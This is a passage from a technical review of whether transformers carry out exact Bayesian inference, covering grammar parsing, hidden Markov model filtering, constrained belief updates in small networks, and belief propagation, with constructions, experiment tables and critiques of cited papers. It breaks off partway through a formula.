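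With several shapes, the construction can be less accurate. It adds α to a word's score for every shape that permits the word. If three shapes permit one word and two permit another, the first word becomes e^α times as likely as the second, or about 22,000 times for α = 10. Raising α to reduce the error makes this imbalance worse. The number of shapes also doesn't indicate how probable each one is.

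The theorem therefore shows exact parsing, meaning finding every permitted continuation, but not exact inference. One could get the correct probabilities by running fixed-tree belief propagation once per shape, with the unread words masked, then summing the results and rescaling. That would replace simple look-ups with the products and sums of the earlier constructions, and it would still need c copies of the computation.

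### Trained decoders on trees of height six

The harder grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li have seven levels, counting the root and the words, with three symbols at every level below the root. Rules have two or three children, and all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. The hardest grammar has three or four rules per symbol, and its typical strings are about 250 symbols long. The networks were the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, and were trained on 4.9 billion symbols.

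Nandakumar and colleagues offer their theorem as a framework for these experiments, but as stated it doesn't cover these grammars, because one symbol can have rules of both lengths. Splitting such a symbol into two, one for each length, would fix this but add more rules. The number of heads is a bigger difference, since the trained networks have 12 per layer and the construction could need something like 10⁸⁸.

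In one test, the networks generated strings, either from scratch or after 50 given symbols, and most of the complete strings belonged to the language. This is a demanding test of whether the networks choose permitted symbols, since getting 99% of 250-symbol strings right allows an error rate of only about 0.00004 per symbol. Memorisation can't explain the result, because the patterns of symbols partway down the tree varied so much across 20,000 generated samples that the networks must be able to produce at least 400 million such patterns, more than their number of weights.

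Allen-Zhu and Li also compared the networks' next-symbol probabilities with the true ones, a comparison the theorem does not cover. The next table gives the average divergence per symbol on the hardest grammar, along with the accuracy of linear probes at recovering parse-tree symbols from the final vectors.

| How attention uses position | Divergence from the true probabilities | Probe, middle of the tree | Probe, just below the root |
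|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions (the original GPT-2) | 0.00455 | 94.3% | 85.9% |
| Relative positions | 0.00043 | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Rotary positions | 0.00060 | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Learned weights that depend only on distance | 0.00093 | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Fixed averages over recent symbols | 0.00112 | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Untrained network | not given | 44.6% | 68.6% |

For the network with relative positions, the divergence totals only about 0.1 over a typical string. The outputs of these decoders are therefore close to exact on the typical strings tested. The original GPT-2 design has a divergence about ten times as large.

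The two networks whose attention ignores the symbols are the closest to the theorem. In the simpler one, each layer has eight heads, each averaging over a different window: the last 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 symbols. It still beats the original GPT-2 design. Attention that depends only on position can therefore work well without a separate head for every shape, presumably because the feed-forward networks do the computation that depends on the symbols. But this network doesn't match the best ones, so attention that responds to the symbols does help.

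### Do these networks use dynamic programming?

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that they do, based on what the vectors store and where the heads attend. A second set of probes, limited to the vectors at the end of a phrase or right next to it, recovered the phrase's symbol almost perfectly. The theorem's construction stores the symbol in the same place. Symbols nearer the root became readable in later layers and later in training.

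Attention heads attend more to certain distances whatever the symbols are, so the analysis subtracted the average attention at each distance. Positions at the end of a phrase still attended more than expected to the nearest ends of other phrases. Dynamic programming would need such a pattern, because to combine two neighbouring phrases into a larger one, the network has to bring the first phrase's symbol, stored where that phrase ends, to the end of the second.

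I'd expect a network running dynamic programming to look like this, but other networks can look like this too.

The network with fixed averages cannot attend selectively to phrase endings, yet it predicts well and its vectors contain the parse symbols as clearly as the other networks' vectors do. Attending to phrase boundaries may be how the other networks find these symbols, but it isn't necessary.

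The probes also look only for symbols in the correct tree. A decoder reading an ambiguous string often can't tell yet which phrases are real, so exact inference requires it to keep the alternatives and their probabilities, which the probes don't test for. The attention pattern also doesn't show whether the decoder computes correct probabilities or only which words are permitted, since, as Allen-Zhu and Li note, both versions of the algorithm read from similar positions. They call their findings "strong evidence" that decoders largely mimic dynamic programming, whichever implementation the decoders use. That seems too strong without interventions, particularly because they count exponentially many implementations, so few patterns would contradict the claim.

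Later work somewhat strengthens the case. In *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) also found that trained decoders match the grammar's next-word probabilities and that parsing information builds up layer by layer. However, Parley points out that their experiments used trees of only one shape, which avoids the main difficulty.

Parley instead trained networks on varying trees and compared their loss on held-out sentences with calculated values. The held-out sentences all came from trees with three children per parent. Early on, a network that uses only the last few words can't distinguish a phrase formed by the final three words from one formed by the final two. For the grammar in the experiments, this confusion should raise the loss from about 0.69 to 1.21, and the loss did plateau near 1.21. The network's later plateaus matched the loss of an Inside-Outside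 algorithm given only the lowest two levels of rules, and then of one given all three. These matches are evidence about the probabilities the network assigns, not just about which words it treats as permitted, although many methods could produce the same average loss.

The same experiments suggest that trained networks reuse computation across shapes. The grammar has 1,872 shapes, but the six-layer network had only 16 heads per layer. Only about one in 8,000 training sentences had the same shape as the test sentences. By the final checkpoint, the network had trained on roughly 33,000 examples of this shape, out of some 10¹⁶ possible sentences, and its loss was close to the optimum.

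Even so, networks that predict equally well can have different internal vectors. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained some networks on one part of a grammar and then on the whole. This improved final performance only for networks that were tiny relative to the grammar, but it consistently made the internal vectors reflect the grammar's parts more clearly.

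## Hidden Markov models: tracking the hidden state in logarithmic depth

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence from a chain of hidden states. At each step the state changes at random according to a table of transition probabilities, and the new state produces a visible symbol according to a table of emission probabilities. Filtering means computing the belief state, the distribution over the current hidden state given the symbols so far.

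Viewed as a tree, a hidden Markov model is very lopsided, with one observed leaf at each level. Its height grows in proportion to the number of observations n, so using one layer per level would take about n layers. About log₂ n layers are enough if each position can store a matrix. Trained networks have come very close to the right answers on some hidden Markov models, but the easier ones need only a short memory, so success on them is only weak evidence that a network has learned the logarithmic-depth method.

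### One update per observation

Let b_t(s) be the probability of state s after t observations. When the next observation o arrives, the belief becomes

b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ E(o | s′) · Σ P(s → s′) · b_t(s), summed over all s,

where P is the transition table and E the emission table. This is belief propagation on a chain. The sum is the message from the previous state, and the factor E(o | s′) is the message from the observed symbol. Filtering needs only the messages that travel forwards, so a decoder can do it at every position.

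Each belief depends on the one before, so computing them in order takes one layer per observation, just as passing messages through a tree one level at a time takes one layer per level. A 12-layer network working this way could filter only about 12 observations.

### Eight observations in three layers

Before rescaling, each update multiplies the belief by a matrix, A_o(s′, s) = E(o | s′) · P(s → s′). The belief after eight observations is therefore proportional to

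A_{o8} · A_{o7} · … · A_{o1} · b_0,

and the network can group these products in any way that keeps their order. The q-by-q table on trees relies on the same property.

Suppose a hidden Markov model has two states and two symbols. The state stays the same with probability 0.8, and each state produces its own symbol with probability 0.75. Both states are equally likely at the start, and the observations are 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2. Position 8 starts with the matrix for its own symbol. In layers 1, 2 and 3, one attention head attends to the position 1, 2 and 4 places back, respectively, and the feed-forward network multiplies the matrix found there by the one already stored.

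| Layer | Fetched from | Observations then covered | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | 8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 1 | Position 7 | 7–8 | 0.0475 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.3675 |
| 2 | Position 6 | 5–8 | 0.0191 | 0.0076 | 0.0588 | 0.0319 |
| 3 | Position 4 | 1–8 | 0.00127 | 0.00048 | 0.00433 | 0.00165 |

The last four columns give the matrix entries, where "2 to 1" means the state was 2 before these observations and 1 after them. Applying the final matrix to the starting belief gives 0.00087 and 0.00299, which rescale to 0.226 and 0.774. Updating the belief eight times in a row gives the same result.

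The other positions do the same work at the same time. Position 6 covers observations 5 and 6 after layer 1, so position 8 can use its result in layer 2, and position 4 covers the first four observations after layer 2. When a head would have to look back past the beginning, it attends to a start marker that holds the identity matrix. Each layer doubles the number of observations a position covers, so 1,024 observations take ten layers.

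Computer scientists call this kind of grouping an associative scan. *Yggdrasil* (2026) uses one to train a recurrent network in parallel, with a number of matrix products proportional to n. The transformer version computes more products than necessary because every position forms one in every layer, for a total of 24 with eight observations.

### What the construction costs

*On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) gives explicit transformer weights for this idea. With q hidden states, each position stores its own q-by-q matrix, a second one that it fetches, and six other numbers, for a width of 2q² + 6. The feed-forward network has 4q³ + 2q² hidden units. Five states require a width of 56 and 550 hidden units, but 1,000 states require a width of about two million. The step-by-step method stores only q numbers. This construction stores more because each position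 has to keep an answer for every possible earlier state, as with the table on trees.

The theorem specifies two heads per layer, but the second outputs only zeros, so one head does all the work.

Looking back an exact distance is hard. The construction places the positions along an arc and uses the cosine of the angle between two points as the attention score, so neighbouring positions have nearly equal scores. By my calculation, with 120 observations, the scores have to be multiplied by about 250,000 to keep 99% of the attention on the right position. In the fixed-tree construction, a factor of about 8 was enough for 1,024 leaves.

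The construction leaves normalisation until the end. As with unscaled messages on a tree, the ratios stay correct but the numbers shrink. In the example, they would become too small for an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number after roughly 150 observations. After the last attention layer, Hu and colleagues add a feed-forward network with about log n layers. It first scales the entries up until their sum is close to one, then divides by the sum using the series 1/(1 − c) = 1 + c + c² + …

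### What the two theorems assume

The two theorems Hu and colleagues prove are narrower than their summary of the theory, which is that D layers can fit any hidden Markov model on sequences of length at least 2^D.

One result covers models with deterministic transitions, using numbers whose length in bits grows as log n. This case is almost trivial as stated, because if the starting state is known and every transition is certain, the state at each step is known whatever the observations are. But the proof also handles matrix products in which each symbol selects its own matrix, as long as the matrices don't magnify vectors. That includes tracking an automaton, a machine whose next state depends on its current state and the next input symbol.

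The proof also shows how errors build up, which the fixed-tree construction did not. Each layer can magnify earlier errors by a factor of about 6q, but there are only log₂ n layers, so the total magnification grows no faster than a power of n. The worst-case bound still requires a very small attention error, about 10⁻¹⁵ for five states and 120 observations.

The theorem for random transitions needs many more bits, in proportion to n, because the products shrink. It also assumes that every transition and emission probability is above some fixed positive number, so the entries of any one product differ by at most a fixed factor. Dividing each matrix by a common constant after every layer would therefore keep the numbers in range, and far fewer bits would probably be enough.

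Under the same assumption, the influence of past observations decays exponentially with their age. For any fixed accuracy, a window of recent observations is therefore enough, and neither its length nor the number of layers needs to grow with n. Doubling matters most for models in which old observations keep their influence. Whether a constant number of layers could handle all such models depends on the circuit classes discussed in a later section.

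### Refining all the beliefs together

A network could also start with rough beliefs at every position and improve all of them in each layer. In *Dual Filter*, Chang and Mehta (2025) derived such a procedure from control theory. The initial belief at each position uses only that position's symbol. Each layer then runs backwards through the sequence to compute a weight for every observation, and sums these weights forwards to get new beliefs. The exact filter is a fixed point, so a layer that receives the correct beliefs returns them unchanged.

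The iteration is not guaranteed to reach its fixed point quickly, but in a test with 384 hidden states, 65 symbols and 256 observations, six layers brought the predictions close to the exact ones. The procedure needs no training because it starts with the hidden Markov model's probability tables.

However, it doesn't show that six transformer layers can filter 256 observations, because each layer runs backward through the observations one step at a time, which ordinary attention cannot do. Chang and Mehta call the architecture "transformer-like" and don't present it as a model of a transformer.

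They also trained a six-layer, six-head transformer on data from the same kind of model, whose hidden state moves around a fixed cycle. For one random emission table, the error fell from layer to layer and ended between 0.1 and 0.0001. For another, it stayed high throughout. The transformer did better when only a few symbols were likely to come next, but the experiments don't establish why.

### Training experiments from 2024

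Hu and colleagues also trained decoders with one to seven layers on sequences of 120 observations. Each network had 512 coordinates and eight heads. Each task used a single hidden Markov model, so the network could learn the probability tables as part of its weights. They then measured the longest sequence on which the error stayed below 0.05 or 0.1.

| Task | How far back the evidence matters | Depth needed |
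|---|---|---|
| Random hidden Markov model | A few observations | Constant |
| Linear system with random noise | A few observations | Constant |
| Product of random rotations or reflections | Whole sequence | About log₂ of the length, but seven layers failed |
| Automaton that moves around a cycle chosen by each symbol | Whole sequence | About log₂ of the length |
| The same automaton with 1% random errors | Most of the sequence | About log₂ of the length |
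| The same automaton, with its state rarely revealed | Whole stretch since the last reveal | None of the depths tested was enough |

The logarithmic pattern only roughly fits the doubling argument. On the automaton without errors, the final training loss was 0.68 with six layers and 0.003 with seven. This matches the theory, in which six layers cover 64 observations and seven cover 128. But five layers did about as well as six. On the matrix products, the seven-layer network could not get past length 25, and its loss was still falling slowly after twice the usual training. The researchers attribute this to optimisation.

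In every task with logarithmic scaling, the networks also had a lot of help in training, because the target at each position was the true belief or state, which ordinary next-symbol training does not supply. In the hardest task, the network had to predict the next symbol, and only rare symbols revealed the state. It may therefore have failed more because feedback was sparse than because it had too few layers.

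A recurrent network with one layer and 64 coordinates fitted all the tasks at length 120, and it learned faster. It updates its state once per observation, so it has 120 sequential steps and can follow the recursion directly. Shallow transformers also reached length 60 on two of the tasks when they fed their own output back in every 8 or 12 positions, but training took four to seven times as long.

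These networks were small and had a modest training budget, so the results are best read as showing what that setup could learn in 2024. A much more accurate result appeared the following year, on a task that was harder in one way and easier in another.

### A different model in every sequence

In the hidden Markov experiments of *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, every sequence came from a new random model with five states and five symbols. A ten-token header gave the transition and emission tables, so the network had to read the tables from its input and apply them, and could not store one model in its weights.

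The network had nine layers, eight heads per layer and 256 coordinates. (The paper gives its size as 2.68 million parameters, but nine layers with these dimensions have about 7.1 million.) The network trained on sequences of 20 observations. The table shows the average difference between the entropy of the predictions and the correct entropy, for this network and for a variant with no attention in its top two layers.

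| Observations | Full network, error in bits | No attention in top two layers, error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

At 1.5 times the training length, the full network's error is about 170 times as large as at length 20, and at 2.5 times it is about 380 times as large, though still small in absolute terms. This is better than one might expect, because the network learns a separate vector for each position, and those beyond the training length would normally be untrained. The variant also does well at length 20 but then fails badly, so accuracy at that length doesn't guarantee accuracy on longer sequences.

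The paper infers a step-by-step procedure from the gradual growth in error. But nine layers cannot carry out 20 updates one after another, let alone 50, so the network has to handle several observations in one layer. Doubling would need five layers for 20 observations and six for 50, which leaves at least three for reading the header.

It could also rely mainly on recent observations. Each row of the models' transition tables is drawn uniformly at random from all possible distributions, so the influence of an old observation fades quickly. As a rough estimate, it shrinks to about 0.4 of its size at each step, or about one part in 10,000 after ten steps. A good predictor with a short window could therefore look almost exact on this test. Random models were also the easy case in the 2024 experiments.

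Because entropy can match even when the probabilities are wrong, the paper also compares full distributions at length 20, reporting a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018. These figures cannot both be right, because a divergence that small limits the average total variation distance to about 0.0074. The paper also describes the target as the next symbol in one place and the hidden state in another. The predictions may well be very accurate, but the full-distribution comparison needs correcting and does not cover lengths 30 and 50.

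The result also depends on the setup. In a comparison of architectures, a transformer of supposedly similar size had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times the earlier error. Mamba, a recurrent design whose updates depend on the input, had an error of 0.024. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had 0.411 and did no better than a network with neither attention nor recurrence. The recurrent network won in the 2024 result, probably because it could build one fixed set of matrices into its weights, whereas here the LSTM had to remember new ones from the header and multiply by them.

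### Exact filtering or a short window?

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) treats exact filtering as demonstrated and asks whether transformers can choose between classes of model. That seems premature. Testing a network on data that violate its training assumptions, as in the truncated-tree experiments, would be more informative. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) does this for a different kind of source. At position 1,024, an ideal predictor that kept the training assumptions would lose 2.299 bits relative to one that knew the new source, and three transformers lost between 2.300 and 2.309. Nobody seems to have run this test on hidden Markov filtering.

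Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found direct evidence that a transformer can rely on a short window of past symbols. They trained a small transformer on a single three-state hidden Markov model, and one layer with one head was enough. Its attention went mostly to recent symbols, and its output weights almost equalled those of the best linear predictor using the last eight. However, they measured only how often the network's most probable symbol was correct, so a network could score well without giving exact probabilities.

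They also gave 12 existing language models sequences from 75 hidden Markov models, without the probability tables. The predictions generally approached the optimum as the sequences got longer, but no single algorithm matched the predictions in every case. In Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, probes could recover the belief state from almost the first layer. For a hidden Markov model with slow-changing states and noisy symbols, replacing the vectors in later layers steered the predictions towards the new belief, but replacing them in the first three layers did not. In OLMo-2-1B, probes could also recover the belief state, but replacing the vectors did not steer the predictions at all.

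The quantity that best steered Qwen's predictions came from a short-window predictor. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations of this kind instead of optimal step-by-step inference. The interventions make this more convincing than probes alone would, but Dai and colleagues compared only a few candidate algorithms. The short-window predictor was the best of those, and the model may use a different one.

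Training can also produce the doubling method. Dai and colleagues describe work by Li and others on language models trained to combine a series of permutations. Some models learned an associative scan and others learned a heuristic based on parity, and the choice of earlier training tasks could control which one they learned. The result depends on every permutation in the series, so a short window cannot solve this task, although it can come very close on most random hidden Markov models.

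## One attention layer: the approximate update that trained weights follow

Exact filtering updates the belief once per observation. A single attention layer can't chain updates in this way, because it only adds up separate contributions from the positions it attends to. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the form belief updating takes under this restriction and compares it with the weights of trained single-layer networks. The two agree closely for a family of small hidden Markov models called Mess3. Attention computes an approximate belief, and the feed-forward network then adjusts it towards the exact one.

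### Mess3 and the geometry of beliefs

Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, the state moves to each of the other two states with probability x and stays the same with probability 1 − 2x. The new state then produces its own symbol with probability α and each of the other symbols with probability β = (1 − α)/2. The examples below use x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, one of the settings in the paper.

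A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to one, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each observation moves the point. The set of points that sequences of observations can reach is called the belief-state geometry, and for Mess3 it is a fractal.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found this fractal inside a trained transformer. They used linear regression to map the 64 coordinates of its last-layer vectors to the exact beliefs, and the mapped vectors reproduced the fractal in fine detail. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone doesn't create the fractal.

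The Mess3 result is weaker evidence than the pictures suggest. With the parameters above, the probability that the next symbol is 1 equals 1/3 + 0.22 · (belief in state 1 − 1/3), so any network that predicts the next symbol well must have something close to the belief in its last layer. A second process, Random-Random-XOR, is a better test because some of its 36 belief states give the same next-symbol probabilities. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). However, the beliefs were readable only from all the layers together. Shai and colleagues also noted that they had not tested whether the network contains a circuit for Bayesian updating.

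### One correction per symbol

The constrained update of Piotrowski and colleagues starts from the stationary distribution π, which gives the long-run share of time spent in each state. For Mess3, this is 1/3 for every state. For each symbol so far, the update adds the change that this symbol alone would make to the belief about the current state:

constrained belief at d = π + Σ [P(state at d | symbol at s) − π], summed over all positions s up to d.

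The latest symbol changes the belief in its own state by α − 1/3 and the belief in each of the other states by β − 1/3. An older symbol has a smaller effect because the state may have changed since. One transition multiplies the difference between any two states' probabilities by (1 − 2x) − x = 1 − 3x, so a symbol n steps back contributes (1 − 3x)ⁿ times as much as the latest one. For x = 0.15, these factors are 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and so on.

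Suppose the sequence is 1, 2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary distribution | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correction for symbol 1, one step back | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Correction for symbol 2, the latest | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Constrained belief | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| Exact belief | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

After symbol 1, the exact belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the transition changes it to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). Multiplying this by the probabilities of symbol 2 (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and rescaling gives the last row.

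The two methods rank the states in the same order, but the constrained belief in state 3 is too low. Each symbol subtracts a fixed amount from it, whereas in the exact update each symbol multiplies it by a factor. Expanding the exact update around π and dropping every product of evidence from different symbols gives the constrained update. The constrained update is therefore accurate when each symbol carries little information (α near 1/3) and inaccurate when symbols are very informative. For example, at x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, ten 1s in a row would give state 1 a "probability" of 3.1.

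The constrained update is also not the best possible weighted sum. It treats each symbol as if it were the only one, but neighbouring symbols often reflect the same state, so it counts some evidence twice. In the example, it discounts older symbols by 0.55 per step, while the weighted sum with the smallest squared error over long sequences would discount them by about 0.47. After a long run of 1s, the exact belief in state 1 settles at 0.82, the best weighted sum gives 0.81, and the constrained update gives 0.93.

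The main formula in the February 2025 version of the paper also has a mistake. It averages over the previous states without weighting them by how likely each was to produce the symbol, so a single symbol 1 would give (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) instead of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The error affects only the length of the correction, not its direction, so it matters little for the comparison with the weights. The appendix includes the correct formula, which the table above uses.

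### Predictions and weights

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of x and α. Each had one layer, 64 coordinates and 256 hidden units, and was trained on about 15 million symbols. They then examined the networks on every sequence of up to ten symbols.

To carry out the constrained update, a head needs attention weights that depend only on distance and value vectors that depend on the symbol. Softmax weights must add up to one at every position, so they can't equal 1, 0.55, 0.30 and so on. But the formula fixes only the product of an attention weight and the length of the value vector it multiplies. The residual connection also adds the input vector, which can make up the difference at the current position.

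| Prediction | Result in trained networks |
|---|---|
| Attention to an earlier position shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, whatever the symbols | Close match, almost independent of the symbols |
| Value vectors for the same symbol are parallel, and the three directions point to the corners of a triangle | Three clear clusters at the corners |
| A position that receives more attention from the next one has a proportionally shorter value vector | Held, including the unusual first position |
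| Input vectors are parallel to the value vectors | Held, but with the wrong sign at the first two positions |
| The vectors after attention form the constrained geometry, not the exact one | Good match for α from 0.2 to 0.6, gradually worse outside |

The third prediction is especially specific. Position 2 attends to position 1 much more than later positions attend to their predecessors, and the value vectors at position 1 are correspondingly shorter. A rough resemblance between attention and exponential decay wouldn't produce this pattern. The wrong signs at the first two positions remain unexplained.

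The constrained beliefs lie in a plane, so the vectors after attention should vary in two directions. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the two main directions account for 46% and 42% of the variance, nearly equal shares, as expected for a symmetrical triangle. A third direction accounts for another 10%. At x = 0.5 and the same α, the first two directions together account for 80%. The formula thus describes most of the variation after attention.

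The constrained update may match trained weights well only where it gives valid probabilities. At x = 0.15, it does so for sequences of any length only if α is between about 0.18 and 0.63. Outside this range, it gives negative values for some sequences, so a network might do better by departing from the formula. The similarity between this range and the range with a good match could be a coincidence, because the paper gives one range of α without tying it to a value of x.

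The constructions in earlier sections begin with an exact algorithm and choose weights to carry it out. The analysis here also starts from the exact update, but then removes whatever attention cannot do and derives the approximation that remains. *Simplex Progress Report—July 2025*, from the research organisation where Shai and Riechers work, describes the approach this way and adds that the theory fits the vectors after attention well, "though not perfectly". The parameters of the data fix the formula's rate of decay and directions, so the trained weights could have failed to match it.

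However, the paper explains that the researchers first noticed the (1 − 3x)ⁿ decay in the attention weights and took it as a reason to adopt the theory, so the decay is weaker evidence than if they had derived it beforehand. The relation between attention and the lengths of the value vectors is better evidence, as is the need for a second head.

### When one head is not enough

If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. The state is then less likely to stay where it is than to move to either one of the other two states, so evidence for state 1 now is evidence against state 1 at the next step. At x = 0.5, the largest value allowed, the factors are 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce these alternating signs with a single value vector per symbol.

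Two heads can produce contributions that alternate in sign with distance. One head handles even distances, the other handles odd distances, and their value vectors point in opposite directions. The trained two-head networks had opposite value vectors, and their combined contributions alternated in sign as predicted. With one head at x = 0.5, the final geometry was distorted and the predictions were worse. One layer with two heads did well at every setting tested.

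The one-head networks failed when trained with 256 hidden units, but this does not prove that exact inference needs two heads. A single head with weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on would send each sequence of a given length to a different point, and a large enough feed-forward network could compute the correct belief from that point. A wider network may well succeed with one head.

According to the theory, the number of heads depends on how many different patterns of decay the data require. Simplex published predictions for networks trained on two independent Mess3 processes at once, before running the experiment:

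| Factor per step in each process | Heads predicted |
|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 |

The last case needs fewer heads than the one before it because the two processes can share heads. One head covers even distances for both processes and the other covers odd distances, with opposite signs for the second process.

Additional heads of this kind don't help with every process. In Random-Random-XOR, an earlier symbol carries information about the current hidden state only in combination with other symbols, so every correction except the latest is zero. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on this process must therefore do something that the constrained update doesn't describe.

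### What the feed-forward network adds

After attention, the feed-forward network has to supply the missing products of evidence, using only what attention has brought to each position. Piotrowski and colleagues describe its effect as a continuous warping that stretches some parts of the constrained geometry and compresses others until it resembles the exact geometry. They leave the mapping's precise form open. In the published version, they extend the analysis to networks with several layers, where later layers refine the approximate beliefs further.

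With unlimited precision, a feed-forward network could identify the whole sequence from the attention output, a single point in the plane, and output the exact belief. This is possible because at x = 0.15, no two sequences of the same length have the same constrained belief. Two could coincide only if 0.55 were a root of a polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and no rational number between 0 and 1 is a root of such a polynomial.

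In practice, some points are too close together for this. When x is below 1/6, the older symbols can together outweigh the latest one, and different parts of the fractal overlap.

| Sequence | Constrained belief | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.464, 0.472, 0.064 | 0.441, 0.412, 0.147 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.472, 0.464, 0.064 | 0.412, 0.441, 0.147 |

A smooth mapping can easily raise the third number from 0.064 to 0.147, but it would also have to separate the two points and reverse their order, making state 1 more likely than state 2 in the first row and less likely in the second. The third direction of variance might help if it contains the latest symbol separately, but the variance figures don't show whether it does.

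Fixing this would reduce the training loss very little. If the network gave both sequences the average of the two exact beliefs, the first two numbers in each belief would be off by about 0.014, but the next-symbol probabilities would be off by only about 0.003. A network can therefore predict Mess3 very well while giving the same belief to sequences that exact inference would distinguish.

Much longer training doesn't seem to remove the error completely. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 four-layer networks on Mess3 with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85 for ten million steps, ten times as long as in the 2024 study. A linear probe recovered the exact beliefs more and more accurately throughout. But in one network trained for 100 million steps, the probe's error later rose again and then appeared to level off. This is consistent with the network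 settling on a nearby representation that it can compute. However, a simple model of that idea did not match the measured curve quantitatively, and the evidence comes from only one network.

### Later work on belief states

The small network that Dai and colleagues trained on another three-state model also adds up evidence from recent symbols. Its output weights matched the best linear predictor's more closely as the predictor's window grew, up to about six symbols. Its output was therefore close to the best weighted sum, whereas the Mess3 networks seem to use a cruder sum and correct it afterwards. This may be because the data differ, or because Dai and colleagues compared output weights rather than attention weights.

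Most of the later work concerns which beliefs a network represents, not which weights compute them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined three Mess3 processes with two others, so that each symbol encoded the outputs of all five. A joint belief about five independent three-dimensional processes varies in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs need only ten. The trained networks used about ten, with each process in its own set of directions. Keeping separate beliefs loses no information when the processes are independent, because the joint belief is their product. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions later, so they followed an approximation early in training even though exact prediction required more dimensions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports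 similarly separate beliefs for two interacting agents, one of which follows Mess3.

Two other studies used models closer to ordinary language models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text that depended on a hidden variable with eight states. The model's vectors contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief. They tracked this belief better than the vectors of a control model that had seen the eight states equally often, with an R² about 0.08 higher. The paper attributes the difference to the first model having learned how one state constrains the next.

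Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six existing language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. On Mess3, the probes found no more information about beliefs than about next-symbol probabilities, as expected when the two are linearly equivalent. The researchers therefore also used 30 newly designed hidden Markov models whose beliefs contain more information than the next-symbol probabilities. When they edited the directions found by the probes, inserting an unrelated belief made the language models' predictions much worse, while other edits barely changed their accuracy.

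Qwen3.5-9B, one of the language models, typically predicted only as accurately as a predictor that uses the last three to five symbols. Balcells and colleagues found that a separate readout trained on the internal vectors often predicted better than the model itself. The vectors of these large models thus seem to contain a more accurate belief than the models use in their predictions.

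## Graphs supplied in the input: two heads and one layer per round of messages

In most of the constructions so far, the weights contain the probability model and only the observations change. General inference is harder because the same weights have to work for whatever variables, connections and probability tables the input describes. The random hidden Markov models in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* met only part of this requirement, because the header supplied new tables but every model was still a chain.

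In March 2026, Greg Coppola's *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* proposed running belief propagation on a graph supplied in the input, using two attention heads and one layer per round of messages. This can work on trees, but the paper's update ignores the probability tables and lets evidence return to the node it came from. Giving each message its own token fixes both problems. On graphs with loops, even correct message passing is only approximate, and no known efficient method is exact on every graph.

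### Factor graphs and rounds of messages

A factor graph has two kinds of nodes, variables and factors. Each factor is a table that gives a non-negative weight to every combination of values of the variables it connects. The probability of a full assignment is the product of its weights from all the tables, divided by the partition function Z, which is the sum of that product over all assignments. The trees in earlier sections are factor graphs in which M is a factor that connects a parent and its two children.

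If every factor f connects two variables, the message from u to a neighbour v is

msg(u → v, b) ∝ Σ f(a, b) · evidence(u, a) · Π msg(w → u, a), summed over all a,

where the product covers every neighbour w of u except v. Without this exception, v would receive its own evidence back and count it twice.

One round updates every message at once, and a tree needs as many rounds as its diameter. Updating messages in sequence can be faster for evidence that travels in one direction. Coppola's earlier paper, *The Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network* (2024), describes a chain of eleven yes-or-no statements in which each statement copies the one before. Observing the first statement settled all the others in one iteration, presumably because the updates ran from first to last. Observing the last one took twenty iterations. A transformer layer updates all positions at once, so neither direction is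 faster.

### Fetching two neighbours

Coppola gives every node of the graph a token with eight numbers: the node's current belief (the probability that it is true), four table entries, the type of node, its own index and a neighbour's index. In each layer, one head finds the first neighbour and copies its belief, and the other head does the same for the second neighbour. The feed-forward network then computes

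new belief = σ(logit m₀ + logit m₁),

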